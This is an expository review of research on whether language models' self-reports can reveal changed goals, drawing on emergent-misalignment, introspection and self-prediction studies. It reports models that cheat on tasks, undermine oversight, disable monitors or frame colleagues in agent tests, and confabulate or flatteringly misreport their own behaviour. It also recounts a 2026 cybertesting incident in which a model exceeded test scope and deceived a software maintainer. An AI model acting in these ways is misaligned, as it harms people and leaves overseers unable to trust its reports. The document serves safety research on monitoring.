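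This design goes back to *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues later repeated its three experiments on models whose weights anyone can download, in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). In one, they trained a model to prefer risky options, such as an even chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. In another, they trained a model to write code with security holes. The third used Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word without using it or letting the other person guess it. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

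| Trained behaviour | Example of a question | Correct self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% |
| Insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which word do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | The same | 68% |

The game comes closest to the question of motives, since the researchers ask the model what it wants. In one version of the question, the model picks from a list of ten words, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. But training on many conversations that lead up to "ring" might make the model more likely to use that word in any answer, and these figures do not show whether the model is reporting a goal or only favoring the word.

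Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity produced about as many correct self-descriptions as fine-tuning did. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using one in place of the other gave correct self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. This is evidence against a general ability to detect any change in the model's own weights. Each trained change seems to produce its own self-description, so a model that correctly reports one change may still miss another.

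### Emergent misalignment

All three experiments asked about the habit that the researchers had trained. Motivational drift, however, is by definition unintended. Its closest laboratory counterpart is emergent misalignment, which Betley and a different group of colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Kaplan mentions that one model asserted that AI should enslave humanity.

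A minority of the answers were harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had evidently learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

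*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that a model can become broadly misaligned without being trained on code. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on wrong advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every resulting model was broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, even though the only training signal was a higher reward for wrong answers.

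That result matters for continual learning because a product such as Composer also learns from rewards. But rewarding a model for being wrong is artificial. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, though these models did deceive and undermine oversight more often.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why the effects of such narrow training spread. A model first learns to imitate the many characters in its training text, and later training settles it on one of them, a helpful assistant. Each further training example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Slipping security holes into a stranger's code suggests a character who is malicious or careless in other ways too, but writing flawed code for a security course does not, because the students need it.

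Evidence from inside the models supports this. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training and found that a pattern they named the "toxic persona" had become more active. Strengthening this pattern in the original model caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. Nadaf found a similar structure in a smaller model before any bad training. Blocking it throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad habit, so the block may have prevented more than the change of character.

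### Self-ratings after misalignment and realignment

Nobody trains an emergently misaligned model to describe itself as harmful, so it is a good subject for testing self-report. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another copy on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to undo the effect by training each copy further, on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code. Including the three originals, this produced 15 models.

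They measured three things in each model and put the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Measured harm.** The model answered 320 provocative prompts, such as requests for insults or for help with crimes, ten times each. A judge, itself a language model, graded the answers, and only the worst of each ten counted.
- **Stated intentions.** The model chose between a harmless and a harmful course of action in imagined situations.
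- **Self-assessment.** The model picked between labels such as "good" and "evil", rated itself on two kinds of scale, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a label.

| Models | Measured harm | Stated harmful intentions | Self-assessed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Trivia, misaligned | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Trivia, realigned | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
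| Code, misaligned | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Code, realigned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The models rated themselves as more harmful when their behaviour became more harmful, and as less harmful again after realignment. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between self-assessed harmfulness and harmful behaviour was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-report can serve as a monitoring signal. They think the models represent their own tendencies closely enough for simple questions to reveal them, so developers could ask a model about its dispositions during and after fine-tuning, alongside tests of behaviour. They don't think self-reports are enough by themselves, since a model capable of strategic deception could detect its own misalignment and misreport it.

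This result is better than most studies of patients with bvFTD would suggest. Rankin's patients rated themselves much as their relatives remembered them from before the illness, but the misaligned trivia models rated themselves 0.62, far above the original models' 0.04.

The results after realignment are less encouraging. In the trivia models, self-assessed harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14, about four fifths of the way back to the original level, while measured harm fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, less than half of the way back. In the code models, both measures fell a little under half of the way back.

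The smaller trivia models account for most of the gap. Realignment worked well on the full-sized model, whose measured harm fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The averages imply that harm in the two smaller models fell only from about 0.67 to about 0.55, although their self-assessments and stated intentions both improved. A developer who relied on asking these two models would have concluded that the repair had worked. Asking about intentions as well would not have helped, because the two kinds of self-report agreed and both were too favourable.

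A correlation of 0.79 is compatible with this failure because it largely reflects that the answers separate untouched models from badly damaged ones. A developer who has just tried to repair a model needs to know how much harm is left, which is harder to determine.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured harm. A model that gives one harmful answer in ten scores badly when only its worst answer counts, yet it could fairly describe itself as mostly harmless. But the rare harmful answer is often the one that matters for monitoring, and asking the model a general question about its character seems a poor way to find it.

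*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after three common remedies, including further training on good examples, a model can stop giving harmful answers on standard tests but still give them when the prompt contains particular cues. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code caused, but a standard test might not reveal any that remained. Self-reports could be incomplete in the same way, because a model might accurately describe how it behaves in ordinary conversation and leave out how it behaves when a cue is present.

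### Harmful models that choose the aligned description

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, then tested whether the link between self-assessment and harm held for more kinds of training data. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad examples: risky financial advice, dangerous advice on extreme sports, bad medical advice, insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice. They then showed each fine-tuned model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it more closely resembled.

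The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. This was accurate, since 87% to 93% of their answers to provocative questions were harmful when the worst of ten counted. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time, even though 65%, 97% and 92% of their answers, respectively, were harmful by the same measure.

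In a second test, the researchers showed each model a harmful answer and a harmless one, either of which could be its own, and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial-advice model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time but did no better than chance on its harmless ones.

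These figures are weak evidence of whether a model can recognise its own writing, because the insecure-code model chose the harmless text nearly every time, whoever had written it. The original Qwen model had written the alternatives, so whenever the insecure-code model disowned a harmful answer, it claimed one that the model had written before the bad training. Rankin's patients did something similar when they described the people they used to be. One difference is that the original model had been instructed to write these answers as opposites.

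The models were also inaccurate when asked about particular answers. Weckauff and colleagues asked each model to predict the harm score that a judge would give its answer, both before it wrote the answer and with the answer in view. Both times, the models underestimated the harm in their harmful answers and overestimated it in their harmless ones. Seeing the answer improved the predictions only modestly, whereas patients with frontotemporal dementia judged their performance on some tasks fairly well just after doing them. All six models had the same bias, which may be only a habit of giving middling scores.

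The split between the two groups probably occurs in more than one model. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose the misaligned description in 76% to 95% of trials after training on financial, sports or medical advice, and the aligned description in 86% to 99% after training on code, security or legal advice. Nobody yet knows which property of the training data makes the difference, so developers can't tell in advance which kind of model they have. Under continual learning, they may not even know which of a system's experiences changed it.

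Even so, self-assessment shifted a little in the three models that called themselves aligned. On the four kinds of self-assessment question that Vaugrante and colleagues had used, these models averaged between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The code models in the earlier study had averaged 0.36, so the two studies disagree less than they first appear to. A model making a single choice between two descriptions can confidently answer "aligned" despite a partial shift that would show up in an average over several kinds of question.

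Self-reports could therefore be of some use for monitoring. Comparing a system's score with its own earlier score would reveal a jump from 0.04 to 0.28, but not how serious the change was, because the most harmful models did not give themselves the worst scores. The comparison might also raise false alarms. Fine-tuning the original model on harmless data alone and measuring how far the score moves would test for this, but neither study did so.

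A model's self-assessment can also change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. Weckauff and colleagues trained some models on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, and then on the bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice did, but the two groups' behaviour was almost equally harmful.

In each of the six models, one direction of internal activity distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and another distinguished describing oneself as misaligned from describing oneself as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every model, which suggests that the models encode harmful behaviour and self-description separately. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. The directions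 were also nearly at right angles in the models whose behaviour and self-descriptions agreed. Separate encoding may therefore explain how the two can disagree, but not why they disagreed in only half of the models.

### Accurate reports that arrive late

Whether a model describes a change correctly may also depend on how long it has trained. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious or famous characters, such as picking a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had random preferences about five attributes, such as noise and price. For an option x, the value to the character was

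U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight the character gives to attribute i, and the fraction places the option between the lowest and highest possible values of that attribute. The model saw only which option was correct and never the weights.

The researchers could then compare three sets of weights: the ones they had chosen, the ones they inferred from the model's choices, and the ones the model reported when asked in a separate conversation how heavily it had weighed each attribute. The correlation between the first two measures how well the model learned the preferences. The correlation between the last two measures how accurately it described its own choices, which Atkinson and colleagues call faithfulness.

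| Stage of training (Qwen3-32B) | Choices match the trained preferences | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model acted on its new preferences but could barely describe them. After 3,000 steps, its choices had improved only slightly, but its reports had become largely accurate, even though nobody had trained it to report anything. Among the Qwen3 models, only the largest showed this recovery. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights learned to choose about as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers cannot explain.

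This suggests that when a system keeps learning, each new preference guides its behaviour for a time before its self-reports reflect the change. If its preferences kept shifting, its self-reports might always be out of date. The experiment did not test this, because it kept the preferences fixed throughout. The lag may also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. When the researchers let the same model do so, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout, although they ran this check only once.

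Atkinson and colleagues suspect that whether a model reports a new preference accurately depends on where in the network the preference is located. A model processes its input through a series of layers, and in the later version, which reported accurately, the preferences had moved five or six layers closer to the input. They suggest that the part of the model that puts things into words can use only information stored in the layers before it. To test this, they took a 14-billion-weight model that had failed to report accurately and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

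The idea resembles one explanation for patients' lack of insight, in which information about a change exists but does not reach the process that produces self-descriptions. But the model's information became available through more training of the same kind, whereas bvFTD patients do not regain insight as the disease continues.

### Whether "yes, I am misaligned" is knowledge

Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model can call itself misaligned without any access to its internal states. If bad training has made the assistant a malicious character, the model can answer questions about itself as that character would, just as it does with questions about money or gender. Wang and colleagues saw signs of such a character in o3-mini's written reasoning. After training that rewarded wrong answers, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" or called itself "AntiGPT".

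An answer that comes from a role can still be useful for monitoring if the same role also governs the system's conduct. The models trained on financial advice were harmful and called themselves misaligned, so a developer would have been right to believe them, whatever mechanism produced the answer. Such answers become misleading when training changes conduct without changing the role, as may have happened in the models trained on legal and security advice. They would also mislead if the role included lying. The models in these experiments behave like villains who openly admit what they are, but a model that took on the character of a careful fraud would also answer in character, and so would deny being misaligned.

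The role may not be settled either. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models "Who are you?" 100 times each. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer, while most of the emergently misaligned ones gave many different answers and often failed to name the company that made them. Tagade and colleagues conclude that bad training breaks up the assistant's character more than it installs a new one. They used the same Qwen model and some of the same financial and medical data as Weckauff and colleagues. If both findings hold, a model can choose the misaligned description nearly every time without having a consistent self-concept.

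GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception, because it still identified itself correctly. But when the researchers also asked it to answer as a string in the programming language Python, its answers became confused too. That format resembled the training data, which fits the concern that a self-report in ordinary conversation may not reveal a change that appears only in other contexts.

The evidence for real self-knowledge is strongest when the trained change is arbitrary. A model can guess how a villain talks, but no familiar type of character cares twice as much about a washing machine's noise as about its price and prefers the older of two hotels. Atkinson's model could not have reported random preference weights correctly from common sense or a stereotype, so its reports must have drawn on something it learned from the choices.

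Atkinson and colleagues count a report as introspection only if it is both accurate and grounded, meaning that the process the model describes causes the description. A model whose report is accurate but not grounded would be a "correct confabulator". People can be right in this way too. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, participants correctly named what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, but outside observers guessed the same influences.

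To look for grounding, the researchers made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose almost equally well, but only one gave accurate reports. The researchers then measured which added weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, so the accurate models seemed to use some of the same machinery for both tasks. But the two groups' ranges of scores overlapped, and a low score for a single model proves little. The method might eventually help check self-reports about things that nobody can observe from outside, but for now it can only tell groups of models apart.

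The preferences in this experiment also belonged to Gregor Samsa and the other characters, not to the assistant. In Marks and colleagues' view, this difference is smaller than it seems, because the assistant is itself a character that the model plays, and a model might know a good deal about any character it plays. They leave open whether a model could also have goals that belong to no character. If it could, questions to the assistant might not reveal them.

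Researchers disagree about how much access such reports require. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets Betley's result on risky choices as depending on privileged access. But Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls models' untrained ability to report on themselves unreliable and tries to improve it by training.

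### Self-reports that pass the misalignment on

If self-description and conduct come from the same character, then training a model on self-descriptions alone should change its conduct. Tagade and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1. They made one copy misaligned by fine-tuning it on unpopular tastes in art, which sounds harmless but has the same broad effect as fine-tuning on bad advice. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on what the misaligned copy wrote about itself.

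The fresh copy became slightly more misaligned overall than the one that had written the reports. It gave fewer harmful answers in conversation but was more misaligned in tests where it acted as an agent and could, for example, disable a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Self-reports from the original, aligned model had no similar effect. In a separate experiment, mixing self-reports into the harmful training data reduced the resulting misalignment.

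The content of the reports may not be what transferred the misalignment. A model trained on text written by another copy of itself can pick up that copy's traits even when the text seems unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning. Training a fresh copy on the misaligned model's answers about neutral subjects would help separate the two explanations. The transfer result also comes from only one model and one set of training data.

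On either explanation, training on the answers to monitoring questions is unsafe. If a system that learns from all its conversations has already drifted, each round of questions could strengthen the drift, and the change might appear in its actions as an agent before it appears in what it says. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping monitoring conversations out of the training data, but that would be harder if the system's descriptions of itself also reached other agents that were learning from it.

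## Tests of whether a model's self-description is about that model

A model can describe itself correctly without knowing anything about itself in particular. If a new nurse tells her manager that she makes more mistakes at the end of a night shift, she is probably right, but nearly any nurse could say the same, so the manager has learned nothing specific to her. Language models learn from a lot of text about AI assistants, so a model that says it sometimes gives in to an insistent user may only be describing assistants in general. That answer would not help detect motivational drift, because it would stay the same when the model's own goals changed.

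Researchers can test whether a model's self-description is about that model by asking someone else the same question, as Nisbett and Bellows did with outside observers. If outsiders with the same information answer just as well, the self-report is not evidence of privileged access.

### Self-predictions compared with general ones

In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar ran a large test of this kind. They used nine behavioural evaluations, which covered demographic bias, giving in to users, cheating for reward, lying under pressure and other conduct. They tested 12 entries from six companies: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning before answering. The method had four steps:

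1. Divide each evaluation into conditions and measure the model's behaviour in each. In the evaluation of giving in, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.
2. Ask the model to predict its own rate in each condition.
3. Correlate the predictions with the measured rates. A result of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.
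4. Make the same predictions without asking the model about itself. The researchers asked it about "capable AI agents in general", asked other models about themselves, or gave the model's record to an outside analyst, which was another language model (Claude Sonnet 4).

The table gives the average correlations. A dash means that there was no matching comparison.

| Information available | The model, about itself | The model, about AI in general | Other models, about themselves | Outside analyst |
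|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 | – | – | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | – |

Predictions improved when the models had more information, but not when the question was about the model itself. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which reached 0.53 and didn't require asking the model anything.

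The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, but the analyst's advantage over the model with the same record was statistically significant. The 0.35 for other models is partly due to averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers fit its own behaviour only slightly better than they fit other models' behaviour (a correlation of 0.27, against 0.25).

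These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since a model would then have nothing individual to know about itself. Models are nearly alike in academic ability, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. On evaluations of whether agents follow policy, the share was as high as 97%. Self-predictions did poorly there too (0.11 and 0.22 on the two evaluations), and other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21). However, the models saw only the opening of each of these tasks, and even good self-knowledge might not reveal how a long interaction will end.

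When a model had seen the exact questions, its self-predictions helped slightly in predicting its behaviour, beyond what the other models' behaviour already predicted. This small gain was the one sign that a model knew something about itself in particular, but it could also come from reading the questions carefully.

### A flattering bias

Models consistently made more favorable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 0.15 lower for themselves when they had only a description, and 0.09 lower when they had the exact questions. On academic ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs confirming, but the direction is the same as in Rankin's patients, who rated themselves as warmer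 than their relatives rated them.

Plain self-report did poorly partly because of blanket denial. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user in any subject, and a constant answer scores zero by definition. To check whether the models knew more than they admitted, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique in which the respondent says only how many statements on a list are true, not which ones. This did not help where direct questions had failed, which suggests that the models were unaware of the behavior more than unwilling to admit it, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out deliberate misreporting.

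The correlation rose to 0.22 when models were forced to choose in which of two situations they would be more likely to behave a certain way, even though they had only descriptions to go on. They did not have to state an incriminating rate, and comparing two situations may be easier than estimating a rate.

The frontier models' plain self-reports were not clearly better than the smaller models'. On the four evaluations where the two could be compared, the frontier models' correlation was only 0.02 higher, though the uncertainty is wide enough that a modest improvement is possible.

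### What this implies for detecting change

The study's correlations measure whether a model's self-descriptions predict the situations in which it behaves worse. The study did not test whether those descriptions change when the model does. A model could fail to identify those situations and still correctly report that it has become worse overall, which is probably why the result is compatible with Vaugrante and colleagues' finding that misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful. Training had changed those models drastically. After a slight drift, a model might still answer as a typical assistant would.

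Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour the records covered, but the training also changed how they behaved. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections and learns to report that figure from its records. If the same training lowers the actual rate to 20%, the model will still report 30%. It then partly describes its former self, as the patients with frontotemporal dementia did, but in this case the self-knowledge training caused the change.

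An earlier experiment had a more favourable result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and that it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information the records did not contain. A second result is close to what self-report monitoring needs. After the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, the model predicted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, although nobody had trained it on the new answers to the hypothetical questions.

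The two findings may differ because the models were asked different kinds of questions. Binder's models predicted features of a single answer, such as its second character, and a model might do this by partly working out the answer. But a model doesn't work out, in any one conversation, how often it gives in across hundreds of them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such a rate exists only as a policy spread through the weights. If so, self-reports should be better for "what would you do here?" than for "what do you tend to do?", and a question about goals is usually of the second kind.

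Researchers also disagree about what counts as privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Models could appear to know their temperature without meeting this standard. The definition is useful to developers because they have little reason to rely on a model's self-description if an outside observer can get the same information with no more computation.

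### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Delgado stimulated a patient's brain and asked what the patient noticed. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a comparable test for language models (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026). He added a concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected anything. Because he knew what he had added, he could check the answer.

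In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey found the model's activity pattern for "dust" by asking it to tell him about dust, recording its activity just before it answered, and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into its processing and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials, he added the "dust" pattern while the model read the question and wrote its reply.

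A reply counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something, named the right concept, and reported noticing it before it wrote the word. The last condition matters because a model that has already written "dust" for no reason can infer from its own output that something is odd, as an outside reader could.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor the other released models reported one, though some unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. Injecting the same patterns did not increase the model's "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so the injections did not simply make it say yes.

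At these rates, a "yes" is informative, but a "no" is very weak evidence that no injection occurred. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "no" from Opus 4.1 lowers the chance of one only from 50% to about 44%. Monitoring by self-report depends mostly on the "no", because the developer hopes to learn that nothing has changed.

Some failures resembled those of patients. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, even though the concept affected the wording of its denial ("The ocean remains calm and undisturbed"). The model also did much worse without a warning. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies under injection suggested awareness.

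Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. It was apparently checking the word against a trace of what it had been about to say, so its report was more than a guess from the text. However, by altering that trace, Lindsey also got the model to sincerely claim that it had intended a word it never wrote.

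### Detecting an intrusion or only something odd

In Lindsey's main test, "someone has altered my activity" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which something was unusual but no one had altered the model's activity. In these trials, an odd instruction in the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

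Outsiders cannot alter the activity inside the Claude models, so the researchers used models with public weights. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both also reported an injection when the only oddity was in the prompt. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

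Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They compare this to a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Such a program would often be right without examining itself in any interesting sense. They conclude that success in the original test cannot establish introspection, but they do not conclude that models lack it.

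Singh and colleagues also object to experiments by other groups in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on the input words alone, with no access to the model's later processing, predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the most common answer. This objection does not apply to concept injection, because the text is the same with and without the injection.

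Models may take similar shortcuts when they judge their own reliability. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained 10 models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions like those in training, the predictions tracked the models' true accuracy. On questions from other fields, they instead tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer. Consistency is a useful cue to accuracy except when a model is consistently wrong. Similarly, this measure might show no sign of a problem in a system that had firmly adopted a new goal.

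### The follow-ups of late 2026

In November, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied a harder version of the task in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They disturbed a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. They also trained a simple external classifier to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's internal activity. The table shows the accuracy of OLMo 3 32B and of its classifier. OLMo's developers have published its weights from every stage of training.

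| Stage | External classifier | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model's internal activity contained the information, but the model could not report it. This supports the idea that examining a system's internal activity from outside can reveal things that asking the system would miss.

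Rubin and colleagues conclude instead that a model may succeed by picking up the obvious trace the disturbance leaves, without any broader ability to examine its own processing. A similar classifier could locate the disturbance at better than chance even in networks with random, untrained weights. Success also depended heavily on where they put the disturbance. The finished model's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7% when they moved it from the first layer to the seventh.

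In December, Derek Shiller reran a year's worth of concept-injection tests on many models. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), he calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. A model may also deny having mental states because of its self-concept as an AI, regardless of what is happening inside it. Shiller says that only the companies that own the most plausible candidates for introspection can test them, and that those companies should have to show that their models are different.

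Some tests may underestimate models' limited capacity for introspection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a public model with 32 billion weights at first detected only 0.3% of the cases in which researchers injected a concept into it. When the prompt accurately explained how such detection could work, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Answers to control questions unrelated to introspection shifted less. The model's responses also carried up to 43% of the maximum possible information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, information that a mere sense of something odd would not provide.

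Lindsey defined introspective awareness by what a model can do, called it highly unreliable, and wrote that its mechanism might be shallow and specialised. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they are criticising a stronger notion than his. The two sides therefore agree that some models sometimes report a real internal event, and that nobody has shown that they do so through a general ability to inspect themselves.

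Monitoring may not need a general ability of that kind, since a crude alarm would be enough. The larger difficulty is that concept injection temporarily disturbs a network whose weights stay the same. Those weights still determine what activity is normal, so the injection stands out. Motivational drift changes the weights, and therefore changes what is normal. A new goal might then produce no sense of anything unusual, much as a patient whose tastes have changed over five years feels no sudden change. None of the injection experiments tested this.

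Even when a model registers a disturbance, it may not report it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly changed the text that 19 models were in the middle of writing. Every model then assigned lower probabilities to the next words, so each registered the change. Some repaired the text without comment, and almost none reported tampering. Those that mentioned the anomaly attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. These explanations are confabulations, like the reasons people gave in the choice-blindness experiments.

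Models can be just as uninformative about influences that nobody has hidden. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) likewise argues that a model's account of how it wrote a creative text is not a valid example of introspection.

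### Calling an attack harmful, then attacking

In a case from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and were using a version without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, though no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which the model tried to get malicious code into an outside software project and deceived the person who maintained it.

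The institute then recreated the situation in simulation and compared what the model did with what it said. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

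While carrying out the task, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. UK AISI found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Either the model did not accept what it was told, or its mistaken belief that the targets were simulated did not drive the attacks and the justification was closer to a rationalisation.

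The model often correctly answered the institute's question about the consequences of an action. Like the schoolteacher, who knew that his conduct was wrong, it could recognise harm. The incident shows that a developer who interviewed the model in a separate conversation could have been reassured. Asking during the task might not have been better, because the model then had a reason ready for why nobody would get hurt. The incident does not show drift, since nothing suggests that the model's weights changed between the question and the attack.

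Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it identifies a situation as a test may not behave well otherwise.

### What models know about their own version

One simple test of a model's self-description is to ask it which model it is. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026) reports a quick experiment that put this question to recent Claude and OpenAI models without a system prompt, the text that a company places before a conversation. The models correctly named their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size class or version. In an ordinary chat product, a model can usually answer correctly, but only because the system prompt contains the information.

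Variengien also asked models to estimate their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, gave itself about the same score as the small Haiku 5.5. This can be consistent with the flattering bias, because Blandfort and Pawar compared a model's prediction for itself with its prediction for AI agents in general, and a model can rate itself above the average agent while rating both too low.

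He then let the models use the web and write code to test their own abilities. They barely revised their estimates. They made most of the revisions because they found out how recent their training data was and inferred that they must be a newer model. The patients with frontotemporal dementia also failed to correct their estimates after taking a test, although they overestimated themselves.

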